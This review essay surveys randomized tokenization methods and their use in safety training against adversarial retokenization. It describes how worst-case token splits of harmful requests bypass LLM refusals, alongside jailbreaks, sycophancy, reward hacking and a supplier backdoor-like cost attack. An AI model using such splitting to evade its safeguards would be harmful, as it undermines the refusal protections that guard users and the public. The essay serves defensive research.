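Randomized tokenization can still show a model only a small fraction of the possible ways to split a text. In *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024) ran BPE-dropout on the word "tokenization" many times with p = 0.1. It returned the canonical [to, ken, ization] in 97.77% of draws, mostly because the method rarely changes anything at this setting. When it did produce a different split, that split was [to, ke, n, ization] about 85% of the time.

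To get more variety, Cognetta and colleagues kept the canonical tokenization for most words and drew uniformly from all possible tokenizations of each remaining word. For English to German, BLEU was 28.4 with ordinary byte-pair encoding, 29.4 with BPE-dropout and 30.2 with uniform draws for a quarter of the words. Uniform draws also did better on nearly every other measure. The differences are small, though. Each score averages three runs, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance.

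Kudo, by contrast, found that uniform draws (α = 0) made translation worse, likely because they covered the whole sentence, whereas Cognetta and colleagues kept the canonical tokenization for 75% or 90% of the words. Provilkov and colleagues saw an extreme version of the same problem when they used a high p. Their models were trained almost entirely on tiny pieces and couldn't translate canonical text at all. Training evidently needs varied tokenizations but also enough canonical text.

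Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found two similar flaws in StochasTok. One is that it can't produce some valid tokenizations. Suppose the vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but not "revol" or "volution". The tokenization [re, vol, ution] is valid, but StochasTok can reach it only through [revol, ution] or [re, volution], and each of those needs a token that doesn't exist. The model therefore never sees this split, however long it trains.

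The other flaw is that StochasTok favors some of the tokenizations it can reach over others. If it has already split a word into two tokens, one of which can split further in only one way and the other in four, it first picks one of the two tokens with equal probability. It therefore produces one of the five possible results half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time, instead of each a fifth of the time.

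Steger and colleagues propose two replacements:

- StochasTok-Uni decides how many splits each canonical token gets in the same way as StochasTok. It then draws uniformly from all the ways to cut that token into the required number of pieces, so it can reach [re, vol, ution].
- Uniform-K draws uniformly from all tokenizations of the whole text at edit distance k from the canonical one. It can also produce tokens that cross canonical boundaries, such as [peng, uin] in place of [p, enguin], which neither of the other methods can do because they only subdivide tokens.

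Both methods let the researcher choose how much to split, though BPE-dropout controls this only indirectly. On one 15-word sentence, Steger and colleagues found that BPE-dropout added an average of 0.75 tokens with a dropout probability of p = 0.1 and 22.4 with p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, the number added ranged from 6 to 44.

### Fine-tuning on random splits

In their main experiment, Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the spelling questions from Sims and colleagues, using a different tokenization method each time. They then tested the models on questions with canonical tokenizations and with tokenizations drawn uniformly from all possible ones. The "splits" column gives the number of splits per canonical token during training.

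| Method in fine-tuning | Splits | Canonical accuracy | Accuracy on random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| StochasTok | 1 | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| StochasTok-Uni | 1 | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8% | 97.6% |

The canonically trained model lost 29.8 points of accuracy on randomly split text. Training with one random split per ten tokens removed more than half of that loss, and training with one per token removed essentially all of it. Accuracy on canonically tokenized text hardly changed.

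With one split per token, two of the models did better on random splits than on canonical text. The task probably explains this, because finer tokens expose the letters of a word, as in Zheng and colleagues' letter-counting test. The canonically trained model received the same extra information but couldn't use it.

Worst-case tokenizations were much harder. When the researchers searched for tokenizations that would produce a wrong answer, the canonically trained model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Training with Uniform-K raised it to 69.6%, still about 25 points below that model's canonical accuracy, even though the loss on random splits had disappeared. Good results on random splits are therefore weak evidence of how a model will do in the worst case. The researchers also found that fine-tuning with random splits helped GPT-2 XL and a small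 Qwen3 model against worst-case tokenizations.

In the main part of the paper, Steger and colleagues credit much of their new methods' advantage over StochasTok to more uniform sampling. But the new methods also cover more tokenizations, so the researchers ran a further experiment to separate the two factors. They added three-way splits to StochasTok, which widened its coverage but left its sampling biased. They also restricted StochasTok-Uni to the tokenizations StochasTok could already reach, so that its sampling was uniform but its coverage was no wider. Wider coverage made models more robust to the stronger searches, while uniformity alone brought no significant improvement. Against the weakest search, all the methods did about equally well. These results suggest that robustness suffers more when training can never produce some tokenizations than when it produces them too rarely.

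### Pretraining, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

Geh and colleagues suggested building safety into pretraining. Steger and colleagues compared the effects of random splits in pretraining and in fine-tuning, using a model with 50 million parameters. The table shows the model's accuracy on worst-case tokenizations in another set of spelling tasks, such as deleting a letter from a word. The pretraining runs used either canonical tokens or StochasTok with one split per ten tokens, and the Uniform-K runs used one split per token.

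| | Canonical fine-tuning | Uniform-K fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical pretraining | 7% | 43% |
| StochasTok pretraining | 27% | 62% |

Random splits helped at each stage, and helped most when used at both. Using them in fine-tuning had the larger effect, but fine-tuning also used ten times as many splits per token. Part of the improvement came from the model getting better at the task itself, because accuracy on canonical questions also rose, from 62% in the top left cell to 82% in the bottom right.

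The bottom left cell is closest to what would happen under Geh and colleagues' proposal if developers changed only how they tokenize the pretraining data. The model was trained on split text throughout pretraining, then learned its task only from canonically tokenized examples. It kept some robustness, but far less than when the task examples were also split.

Heavy splitting in pretraining also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When pretraining used one split for every two tokens, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on canonical text and fell from 474.7 to 30.3 on text split at that rate. The increase on canonical text somewhat exaggerates the damage, because a model that has learned to write split text must assign some probability to it. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from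 37.8% to 33.0% with canonical tokens and rose from 27.2% to 31.2% with split ones.

A third option is to put solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Steger and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten solved spelling questions followed by a new one that was randomly split. Accuracy was 70.3% when the examples had canonical tokens and 81.8% when StochasTok had split them. The benefit was smaller on general benchmarks, where scores rose, for instance, from 71.3% to 74.0% on ARC-Easy and from 63.0% to 63.9% on a test of common sense.

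The examples had a much larger effect on worst-case tokenizations. Accuracy on spelling questions was 18.8% with five canonical examples and 50.4% with five split ones. The model itself was unchanged, so it must already have been able to answer many of these questions when given a cue. That cue may have been specific to spelling, since split examples show how words break into letters and also raised accuracy on canonical questions from 83.8% to 89.2%.

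### A theoretical limit on the damage

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much retokenization can change a model's output. For each input, they consider the largest change that any tokenization within edit distance k can cause, and then average over inputs. Their theorem puts this average at no more than

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d / (d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

W is the embedding matrix, which turns each token ID into a list of d numbers, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the weights in the rest of the model.

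The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1 in the row for that token. Swapping one token for another moves the 1 to a different row, which is a change of length √2. Swapping k tokens changes at most k columns, so the total change has length at most √(2k). The embedding matrix can multiply this by at most ‖W‖, and the rest of the model by at most (d / (d − 1))² · C₁C₂, which gives the formula. Quadrupling the number of swapped tokens therefore doubles the limit.

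The theorem assumes a model with one layer, but Llama-3.1-8B has 32. It also assumes embeddings of limited size and activation functions (the nonlinear steps in a network) that never enlarge the difference between two inputs.

A more serious gap is that the proof counts swapped tokens, while a split adds a token and shifts every later token one position to the right. For example, splitting the first token of [cats, at, cat] gives [cat, s, at, cat], which differs from the original in all three positions and has a fourth. One split can therefore change many more columns than the proof allows for.

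The formula doesn't depend on how the model was trained, either. Training on random splits would lower the limit only if it led to smaller weights, and the theorem doesn't show that it does. Steger and colleagues found that different tokenizations of a word had more similar hidden states after fine-tuning on random splits, especially in deeper layers, but not after canonical fine-tuning. This fits the accuracy results, although the training experiment by Wolf and colleagues suggests that more similar hidden states may not be enough to make a model refuse.

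### Training for the same answer

The methods so far change only the training data. Wang, Ruder and Neubig (2021), in *Multi-view Subword Regularization*, also changed what training rewards. They worked with multilingual models that learn a task from English examples and then perform it in other languages, where the tokenizer often cuts words into many more pieces. For each example, the model sees the canonical tokenization c and a random one t, and training reduces a loss with three parts:

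loss = −½ log p(y | c) − ½ log p(y | t) + λ · D

The first two parts are small when the model gives the right answer y a high probability under each tokenization. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's two predicted probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how much this agreement counts.

Random splits alone raised the average score of multilingual BERT, an older model, from 67.3 to 68.0 over five tasks. The full method raised it to 68.8, and two larger models also gained more from the full method than from random splits alone. The largest gain on any task was 2.5 points. Fine-tuning took about twice as much computation because the model processes every example twice. Wang and colleagues tested only on canonically tokenized text, so the scores show better transfer between languages but don't directly measure robustness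 to retokenization.

The agreement term is an early form of consistency training, which fine-tunes a model to behave on altered prompts as it already behaves on the originals. The term doesn't use the right answer y, so Wang and colleagues expected it to work on unlabelled text too, but they left that for later work.

### More examples or more tokenizations?

Training on ten tokenizations of every example also means training on ten times as many examples, which might help by itself. Ghosh and Jyothi checked for this when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions. In one version of the training data, every question appeared 30 times in its canonical tokenization. In another, the 30 copies were a mix of canonical tokenizations, splits into single characters and splits to various depths, with length ratios spread evenly between 1 and 3. The table gives average accuracy on science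 questions across all the languages they studied.

| Fine-tuning data | Canonical | Random splits | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Training on varied copies raised accuracy on random splits by 3.0 points, but repeating the canonical version also raised it by 1.9 points. With varied copies, the relative loss from random splits was about the same as before any fine-tuning. Ghosh and Jyothi describe the method as an effective way to reduce sensitivity to tokenization, but their figures support the weaker conclusion that varied copies made the model better overall and avoided the slight increase in sensitivity that canonical copies caused.

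Steger and colleagues, in contrast, eliminated the loss on random splits. Extra training can't explain their result, because their canonical and randomized runs had the same number of steps. They also had about nine times as many questions as Ghosh and Jyothi, and they tested the model on the same kind of question and in the same language as in training. Ghosh and Jyothi trained in English, where Qwen3-8B already handled unusual splits well, and tested mostly in languages where it didn't. The English examples may have left little to improve, and training on split English words may not help much with split Hungarian ones.

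### From task accuracy to refusal

None of these studies measures refusal. The closest parallel is the Llama model that learned to answer spelling questions from canonically tokenized examples and often failed when the tokenization changed. Models similarly learn to refuse from a limited set of canonical examples late in training. If refusal behaves like the spelling task, including random tokenizations in the safety data should help a great deal on typical tokenizations but leave a noticeable weakness in the worst case.

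The numbers may not be similar for refusal. Splitting a word makes spelling questions easier by exposing the letters, but it doesn't make a harmful request any easier to recognise. Steger and colleagues also had their models choose among fixed answers by comparing probabilities, so they didn't test written replies, where the first few words of a refusal can decide the rest.

A model can't do well on multiple-choice questions by giving the same answer whenever the text is oddly split, because the right answer varies. But if all the oddly split prompts in its safety training data were harmful, it could learn to refuse anything with an unusual tokenization, and it would still get a perfect score on a test that used only harmful requests. Safety training on random splits therefore needs to include harmless prompts split in the same way, and so does any test of whether the training worked.

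## Should training re-split the prompt, the answer or both?

A training example for a chatbot has a prompt and an answer, and researchers can randomly split either. The evidence favours splitting only the prompt, which teaches the model to read unusual splits. Splitting the answer also teaches it to write them, which causes several problems and doesn't seem to make refusal more robust. Wolf and colleagues prove two results that explain why the prompt and the answer differ, and they tested safety training that splits both.

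### Random splits in the answer

For each example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the tokens it should predict. A token sequence t has the probability of its text x times the probability of that particular split of the text, so the loss has two parts:

−log P(t) = −log P(x) − log P(t | x)

With canonical answers, a model can reduce the second part to zero by always using the canonical split, but it can't do this if the tokenizer picks the split at random. Suppose the tokenizer turns "cats" into [cats] half the time and [cat, s] the other half. The best the model can do is give each split a probability of one half, which adds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, every time the word appears. A hundred such words, each split independently, add about 69.3 nats.

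A model that almost always uses the canonical split has a higher loss. If it gives [cats] a probability of 0.99 and [cat, s] 0.01, its average loss on the split is 2.31 nats, so training pushes it towards writing [cat, s] half the time.

In general, let q(t) be the probability that the tokenizer draws t for the text x. Averaged over the draws, the loss is

average loss = −log P(x) + H(q) + D, where H(q) = −Σ q(t) log q(t)

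H(q) is the tokenizer's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its splits are. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tokenizer's split probabilities and the model's. The formula follows from averaging −log P(t | x) over the draws, then adding and subtracting the average of log q(t). D is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the tokenizer's, so random splitting raises the lowest reachable loss by H(q). In the example, H(q) is 0.693 nats, and D is 1.61 nats for the model that strongly favors [cats].

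The entropy is highest when all tokenizations are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. This maximum is 1.39 nats for "cats", which has four tokenizations in the toy vocabulary, and more than 614 nats for the abstract, which has over 10²⁶⁷.

### Random splits in the prompt

If training re-splits only the prompt, keeps the answer canonical and counts only errors on the answer, the best possible model is the same as with canonical prompts. The tokenizer draws the split without using the answer, so the split adds no information about the answer beyond the prompt's text. Every split decodes to the same text, so re-splitting loses no information about the prompt.

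For example, suppose the answer to a prompt is "cats" 60% of the time and "dogs" 40% of the time. The lowest average loss is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.673 nats. Splitting the prompt differently doesn't change these probabilities, so the minimum stays the same. If the tokenizer also split each answer in one of two equally likely ways, the minimum would rise by ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, for a total of 1.366 nats.

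The general formula again has three parts. For an answer x with canonical tokenization c, and a prompt in tokenization s, it is

average loss = H(answer | prompt) + D + average of −log P(c | x, s)

The first part is the uncertainty about the answer given the prompt's text, which is 0.673 nats in the example. D measures how far the model's probabilities for the answers are from the true ones, and the last part is the extra loss from not always writing answers canonically. Both are zero for a perfect model, however the prompt is split. Splitting the prompt is therefore like slightly rotating a cat photo when training an image classifier, because the input changes but the right label doesn't.

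This result describes the best possible model, and a short training run on limited data may not come close to it. The result also covers only the tokenizations that training can sample, so the data still need prompts with the canonical tokenization and harmless prompts split in the same way as the harmful ones.

### Evidence from translation

Translation researchers compared these options years earlier. In their setting, the source sentence corresponds to the prompt and the translation to the answer. Provilkov and colleagues trained English-to-French systems with BPE-dropout on the source, the translation or both, and tested them on canonical text. The table shows their BLEU scores.

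| Sentence pairs in training | No random splits | Source only | Translation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 26.94 | 27.98 | 27.71 | 28.40 |
| 1 million | 30.53 | 31.09 | 30.62 | 31.23 |
| 4 million | 33.38 | 33.89 | 33.46 | 33.85 |
| 16 million | 34.37 | 34.82 | not tested | 33.66 |

Splitting both sides worked best with the least data. With the most data, it was worse than not splitting at all, while splitting only the source still helped. This fits the theory. When data are scarce, random splits on either side help by regularizing the model. With plenty of data, the model gets closer to the optimum, and splitting the translations moves that optimum away from canonical output.

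### Splitting both in safety training

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on a mix of everyday instructions and harmful requests, with the harmful ones making up a little under 30%. They used StochasTok to split the prompts and answers at the same rate, measured in attempted splits per canonical token. The unsafe-response rates are for worst-case tokenizations, which they searched for separately for each model.

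| Splitting rate | Length ratio in training | Unsafe responses, worst case | Non-canonical tokens in the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 41.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 37.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 1.7 | 2.07 | 11.5% | 83.7% |
| 2.7 | 2.50 | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| 5.5 | 3.31 | 4.5% | 42.2% |

More splitting made refusal more robust. Fine-tuning without splitting didn't help, since the rate of 41.5% was about the same as the original model's 40.0%. None of the six models gave an unsafe response to a harmful request in its canonical tokenization.

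At the three highest rates, however, the models wrote a large share of their own output in non-canonical tokens. Training that split only the prompts kept this share below 0.1% and made refusal about as robust. At a depth close to that of the 0.3 setting, the worst-case rate was 16.5% with only the prompts split, compared with 20.5% when the answers were split too. The two methods also used different losses, so the comparison isn't clean, but it provides no evidence that a model needs split answers to learn to refuse split requests.

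The drop from 92.3% to 42.2% at the highest rate is puzzling, because a model that matched its training data would write more non-canonical tokens at that rate. Wolf and colleagues don't explain the drop. The training may have been too short for the model to learn such fine splits. Greedy decoding doesn't reproduce the proportions in the training data, so it may also hide some of what the model learned.

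Provilkov and colleagues saw a similar effect in translation. BPE-dropout made the training sentences about 1.25 times as long in tokens, yet the trained systems' translations were nearly normal in length. The researchers attribute this to beam search, which looks for a highly probable translation and so favours common tokens. Random sampling would have produced more of the finer splits.

### Why the tokens in an answer matter

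Readers see the same text however the model splits it, but the model's probabilities become harder to use. If the earlier model that should answer "cats" 60% of the time learns to write "cats" in two equally likely ways but "dogs" in only one, it gives [cats] a probability of 0.3, [cat, s] 0.3 and [dogs] 0.4. Comparing only canonical sequences would then wrongly rank "dogs" above "cats". Many multiple-choice benchmarks compare answers this way, and Steger and colleagues warn that such tests can underrate models trained to write random splits.

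Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for scoring a text by the total probability of all its tokenizations, which they estimate by sampling. For ordinary pretrained models in English and German, this could give noticeably better perplexity than scoring one tokenization, especially on text unlike the training data. Using the total would presumably matter more for a model that had learned to split its output at random.

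The settings that control how a model picks tokens also work differently. Greedy decoding would write "dogs" in the example, although "cats" is the more probable text. Temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, a model that always writes canonical tokens would answer "cats" 69% of the time, but the model with two ways to write it would do so 53% of the time. A temperature this low should favour the more probable answer, but here part of its effect goes into choosing between splits.

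Random splits in pretraining have a related drawback, since pretraining predicts the whole text and has no separate prompt. Steger and colleagues found higher perplexity on canonical text after such pretraining, equivalent to about 0.58 nats more loss per token. On split text, the same model's perplexity was almost as low as the conventional model's on canonical text. But perplexity is based on the average loss per token, and split text has more tokens, so the loss on a whole text was still higher.

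The damage need not be permanent. Steger and colleagues suggest that later fine-tuning could split the input and keep the answers canonical.

Extra tokens also cost money, because most companies charge by the token. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary models sometimes write the same text in different tokens, particularly in languages other than English. Qwen2.5-7B produced the same German translation of a sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28, a price difference of 7.7%. In longer translations by an OpenAI model, when a word first appeared in a non-canonical split, all its later appearances used the same split in 88% of cases.

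To prevent this, Chatzi and colleagues propose canonical generation, which blocks any next token that would make the output non-canonical. It was about as fast as normal generation, and its scores on the tasks they tested were similar or slightly lower.

Canonical generation would probably work less well for a model trained on randomly split answers. If the model writes [cat] as the start of "cats", the method blocks [s], so the model has to continue with something else. This could happen often with such a model, but it rarely happens with one that almost always writes canonical tokens.

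### The cost in accuracy

Wolf and colleagues did not measure benchmark accuracy for splitting rates above 0.3, so we don't know how capable their most robust StochasTok models were. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *FragToken*, which studies how a dishonest supplier could make a model more expensive to run. They split only the answers in the training data and left the prompts canonical.

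Training Llama-3.1-8B on answers split into the smallest possible tokens made it use about four times as many tokens as necessary and lowered its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 81.9% to 72.4%. Nearly all of the loss was in school maths, where accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.0%. With milder and more carefully chosen splits, the model used about 2.5 times as many tokens as necessary and still averaged 80.4%. In a separate test, that version took 2.4 times as long to generate its responses, even though the visible text was about 10% shorter.

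The loss of accuracy must come from the training itself, probably because the model has to relearn how to write in small pieces what it had learned to write in whole words. Entropy can't explain the loss of accuracy. There is only one way to split a text into the smallest possible tokens, so the tokenizer's entropy is zero and the lowest reachable training loss doesn't rise.

At the highest splitting rate, the StochasTok training text was 3.3 times its canonical length. This is between the two levels of splitting that Wang and colleagues tested, so some loss of accuracy seems likely here too. The loss could be larger or smaller than the one they found, because StochasTok splits text at random and also splits the prompts.

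## Does safety training on randomized tokenizations restore refusal?

Training on randomly split prompts restores most of the refusals that unusual splits remove, if the splits are fine enough and some of the prompts are harmful. In the main experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the model gave unsafe responses to 40.0% of harmful requests under worst-case tokenizations before this training, and to between 2.0% and 3.8% afterwards, depending on the method. The training needed no human-written refusals, because the model already refused these requests in their canonical tokenization and could generate the examples itself.

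### How consistency training works

Chatbots often respond well to a plain prompt but badly when the user adds something irrelevant. A model may get a sum right but change its answer when the user says they like a wrong one. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. A model may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request is part of a story. Consistency training trains the model on the altered prompt, using its response to the plain prompt as the target.

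Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. One works on the model's output and comes from earlier research by Chua and colleagues on biased reasoning. The model first answers the plain prompt, and training then makes that answer y more probable after the altered prompt:

loss = −log P(y | altered prompt)

Because the model generates the answers itself, developers can change their rules about what to refuse without rewriting a set of example answers.

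The other method works on the hidden states. It makes the states for the altered prompt resemble those that the original model had for the plain prompt:

loss = average of ‖h(altered) − h(plain)‖²

The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. In early tests, training on all the tokens made the model behave erratically.

Before training anything this way, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching hidden states could help. They gave a small Gemma 2 model a question that suggested a wrong answer, and copied in the hidden states from a plain version of the question. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

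Training on outputs and training on hidden states worked about equally well against sycophancy, but training on outputs did much better against jailbreaks. On one set of jailbreak prompts, it lowered the unsafe-response rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, the rate was 5.7% after training on outputs and 38.1% after training on hidden states.

Both methods can only spread behaviour that the model already has. If the model gives a harmful answer to the plain prompt, training will teach it to do the same for the altered one. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by using only prompts that the model refused in their plain form. Without such a filter, training can make behaviour better or worse. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven methods on 108 models fine-tuned to misbehave. Training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting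 flaws in how a task is scored) but made sycophancy worse.

### Applying it to tokenization

This method suits tokenization well because retokenizing a prompt leaves its text unchanged, so the right response is always the same. With jailbreaks, someone has to decide which additions to a prompt are irrelevant.

Wolf and colleagues start with two identical copies of a chat model. One copy, the reference, is frozen and receives each prompt in its canonical tokenization c. The other, the student, receives the same prompt in a different tokenization t and is trained to match the reference. The responses keep their canonical tokenization, because changing it too would raise the lowest achievable loss.

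In the output version, the reference writes a response y of up to 128 tokens. Both copies then go through that response and predict each token from the ones before it. Let R be the reference's probability for a possible next token v, and S the student's. The mismatch is

D(t) = Σⱼ Σᵥ R(v | c, y before j) × log [ R(v | c, y before j) / S(v | t, y before j) ]

where j runs over the positions in the response. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position, added up over the response.

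Suppose the reference gives a probability of 0.9 to a first word that begins a refusal and 0.1 to one that begins an answer. If the student gives each word 0.5 because the prompt is oddly split, this position adds 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, to the loss. It adds nothing once the student's probabilities match the reference's. A simpler variant, cross-entropy, uses only the token the reference generated and adds −log S for it. This is essentially the output loss of Irpan and colleagues.

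The activation version compares hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

D(t) = average over layers of ‖h(t) − h(c)‖² / ‖h(c)‖²

Here h(t) comes from the student and h(c) from the reference. The loss is the distance that Wolf and colleagues used to measure how far retokenization moves a hidden state, averaged over layers. Later layers have larger states, so dividing by the size of the reference's state keeps them from dominating the average. This version requires no response because it uses only the end of the prompt.

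For every prompt, the software draws eight random tokenizations, with all possible ones equally likely. It computes D for each, but trains only on the two with the largest values and on the canonical tokenization:

loss = [ D(c) + largest D + second-largest D ] / 3

For example, suppose D(c) is 0.1 and the eight random tokenizations give 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.4. The loss is (0.1 + 2.4 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.5, while the average over all nine would be about 1.03. The loss includes the canonical term to stop the student from drifting away from the reference on ordinary prompts.

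Choosing the two worst tokenizations mainly saves computation, because training computes parameter updates for three versions of each prompt instead of nine. It doesn't seem to make the model more robust, since a run that used all nine ended with a worst-case rate of 2.0%, the same as the average of three runs that chose the two worst.

### Results on OLMo-2

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on 5,600 prompts that mixed everyday instructions with harmful requests from AdvBench. They used 320 AdvBench requests for training and kept the other 200 for testing. Of the training prompts, 1,547 were harmful, so each harmful request appeared about five times. The random tokenizations were on average 3.62 times as long as the canonical ones.

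The table shows unsafe-response rates on the 200 test requests. The researchers searched for worst-case tokenizations separately for each trained model, so the low rates don't come from testing a new model on splits that worked only against the old one.

| Training | Most probable response | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| Self-training on canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 42.6% |
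| Supervised training on split prompts | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Consistency, cross-entropy | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Consistency, KL divergence | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Consistency, activations | 3.8% | 3.3% |

The self-training run is the best control because it used the cross-entropy loss and the model's own responses but never split a prompt. Its rate of 32.5% isn't clearly different from the original 40.0%, so further training on the model's own answers can't explain the improvement, which requires splitting the prompts.

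The consistency losses themselves seem less important, because supervised training lowered the worst-case rate just as much, although it reduced benchmark accuracy more. For the supervised run, Wolf and colleagues paired split prompts with fixed answers. They used refusals sampled from the original model for harmful requests and answers from a dataset for harmless ones.

The methods that used split prompts performed too similarly to rank. Wolf and colleagues ran the KL and activation versions three times each with different random seeds, and the worst-case rate ranged from 1.0% to 3.0% for KL and from 1.0% to 8.0% for activations. The other methods had one run each, so their true averages could easily be a few points higher or lower. Even the worst of these runs cut the rate to a fifth of the original.

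The choice of judge doesn't change the conclusion. The stricter HarmBench classifier rated every trained model safer than the original. It gave one of the KL runs a rate of 0.5%, compared with 1.0% from Llama Guard.

### Other models and other requests

The same training also worked on the two smaller models, though less completely on gemma. These are worst-case rates for the most probable response:

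| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | gemma-3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 38.5% |
| StochasTok on prompts and answers | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| Consistency, KL divergence | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Consistency, activations | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Consistency, activations along the response too | 0.5% | 9.5% |

In the last row, the activation loss extends from the end of the prompt to the tokens of the reference's response. Each gemma figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 4.0% and 9.5% may be due to chance.

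After activation training, 22% of Llama's responses to worst-case prompts were degenerate, for example a single word repeated over and over. Llama Guard tends to label such text unsafe although it contains nothing harmful, so Wolf and colleagues counted it as safe. Without that correction, Llama's rate would have been 17.0% instead of 1.5%. The model rarely gave harmful help, but it didn't reliably refuse either. Degenerate responses made up 6% of gemma's responses after activation training and less than 5% of OLMo-2's in every test.

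A bigger limitation is that the training and test requests came from the same collection. AdvBench requests resemble one another in style and subject, so a model could learn to refuse that kind of request when it is oddly split without learning to do so in general. Wolf and colleagues checked this by testing Llama on 200 requests from WildJailbreak, which the training hadn't used. These rates are for sampled responses:

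| Training | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 32.4% |
| Consistency, KL divergence | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| Consistency, activations along the response too | 1.3% | 9.5% |

The training clearly helped with unfamiliar requests, but much less than it did on AdvBench. With the KL version, about half of the original rate remained on unfamiliar requests, compared with about a twentieth on AdvBench. The very low AdvBench rates are therefore probably too optimistic for the full range of harmful requests people might send.

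These rates are for worst-case tokenizations. Wolf and colleagues don't report how often the trained models gave unsafe responses to random splits, but the rate should be lower, since the worst-case splits were found by searching for failures. They measured how much random splits changed Llama's next-token predictions after harmful AdvBench prompts that it hadn't trained on. The average KL divergence from the canonical predictions fell from 0.205 to 0.006 after training. On typical splits of requests similar to those in training, the trained model therefore behaves almost as it does on canonical text.

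### How fine do the splits have to be?

Wolf and colleagues varied the depth of the splits, the mix of prompts and the training method on OLMo-2 to find out what the training needs. Mixed prompts include both harmful and harmless ones. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Method | Prompts | Amount of training | Length ratio | Unsafe responses, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Harmless | 3 epochs | 1.00 | 50.0% |
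| Supervised | Harmless | 3 epochs | 1.30 | 41.0% |
| Supervised | Harmless | 3 epochs | 3.10 | 33.0% |
| Low-rank adapters | Mixed | 5 epochs | 1.00 | 49.0% |
| Low-rank adapters | Mixed | 5 epochs | 2.24 | 20.0% |
| Low-rank adapters | Mixed | 5 epochs | 3.19 | 12.0% |
| Consistency, KL | Harmless | 700 steps | 3.62 | 31.5% |
| Consistency, KL | Mixed | 700 steps | 1.28 | 16.5% |
| Consistency, KL | Mixed | 700 steps | 3.62 | 2.0% |

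The three methods are not budget-matched, because each got a different amount of training. Only comparisons between rows with the same method are fair.

Training on deeper splits gave lower rates with every method. For KL training on mixed prompts, the rate was 16.5% when the training prompts were 1.28 times their canonical length and 2.0% at 3.62 times. One likely reason is that worst-case tokenizations are also deep. Those used in the older probe experiments averaged 2.69 times the canonical length, so training on shallow splits includes few similar examples.

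Depth may not explain the whole difference, though. The shallow splits came from StochasTok, which reaches fewer tokenizations than the uniform sampling used for the deep splits. The wider coverage of uniform sampling could have helped here, as it did in the spelling tests by Steger and colleagues.

### Why harmless prompts aren't enough

Training on harmless prompts alone, even with deep splits, only reduced the worst-case rate from 40% to 31.5%. The same method with harmful prompts included reduced it to nearly zero.

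The result is surprising because harmless training brought the hidden states for split harmful prompts much closer to those for the same prompts in canonical tokenization. The table shows the distance between each model's own last-layer states for split and canonical prompts, measured at the end of the prompt. The worst-case tokenizations are the ones found for the original model.

| Training | Harmful, random | Harmful, worst case | Harmless, random |
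|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.454 | 0.583 | 0.346 |
| KL, harmless prompts only | 0.106 | 0.133 | 0.048 |
| KL, mixed prompts | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.054 |

Training on harmless data reduced the distance for harmful prompts by about three quarters, but the model still answered many of them. On harmless prompts, the distance was about equally small for the two trained models.

The remaining quarter seems to include much of what matters for refusal. The reference produces little refusal signal on harmless prompts, so a student can match it perfectly on them without learning to produce that signal from unusual tokens. Training on harmless prompts makes the student better at reading split text in general, but it needs harmful prompts to learn to reproduce the reference's refusals.

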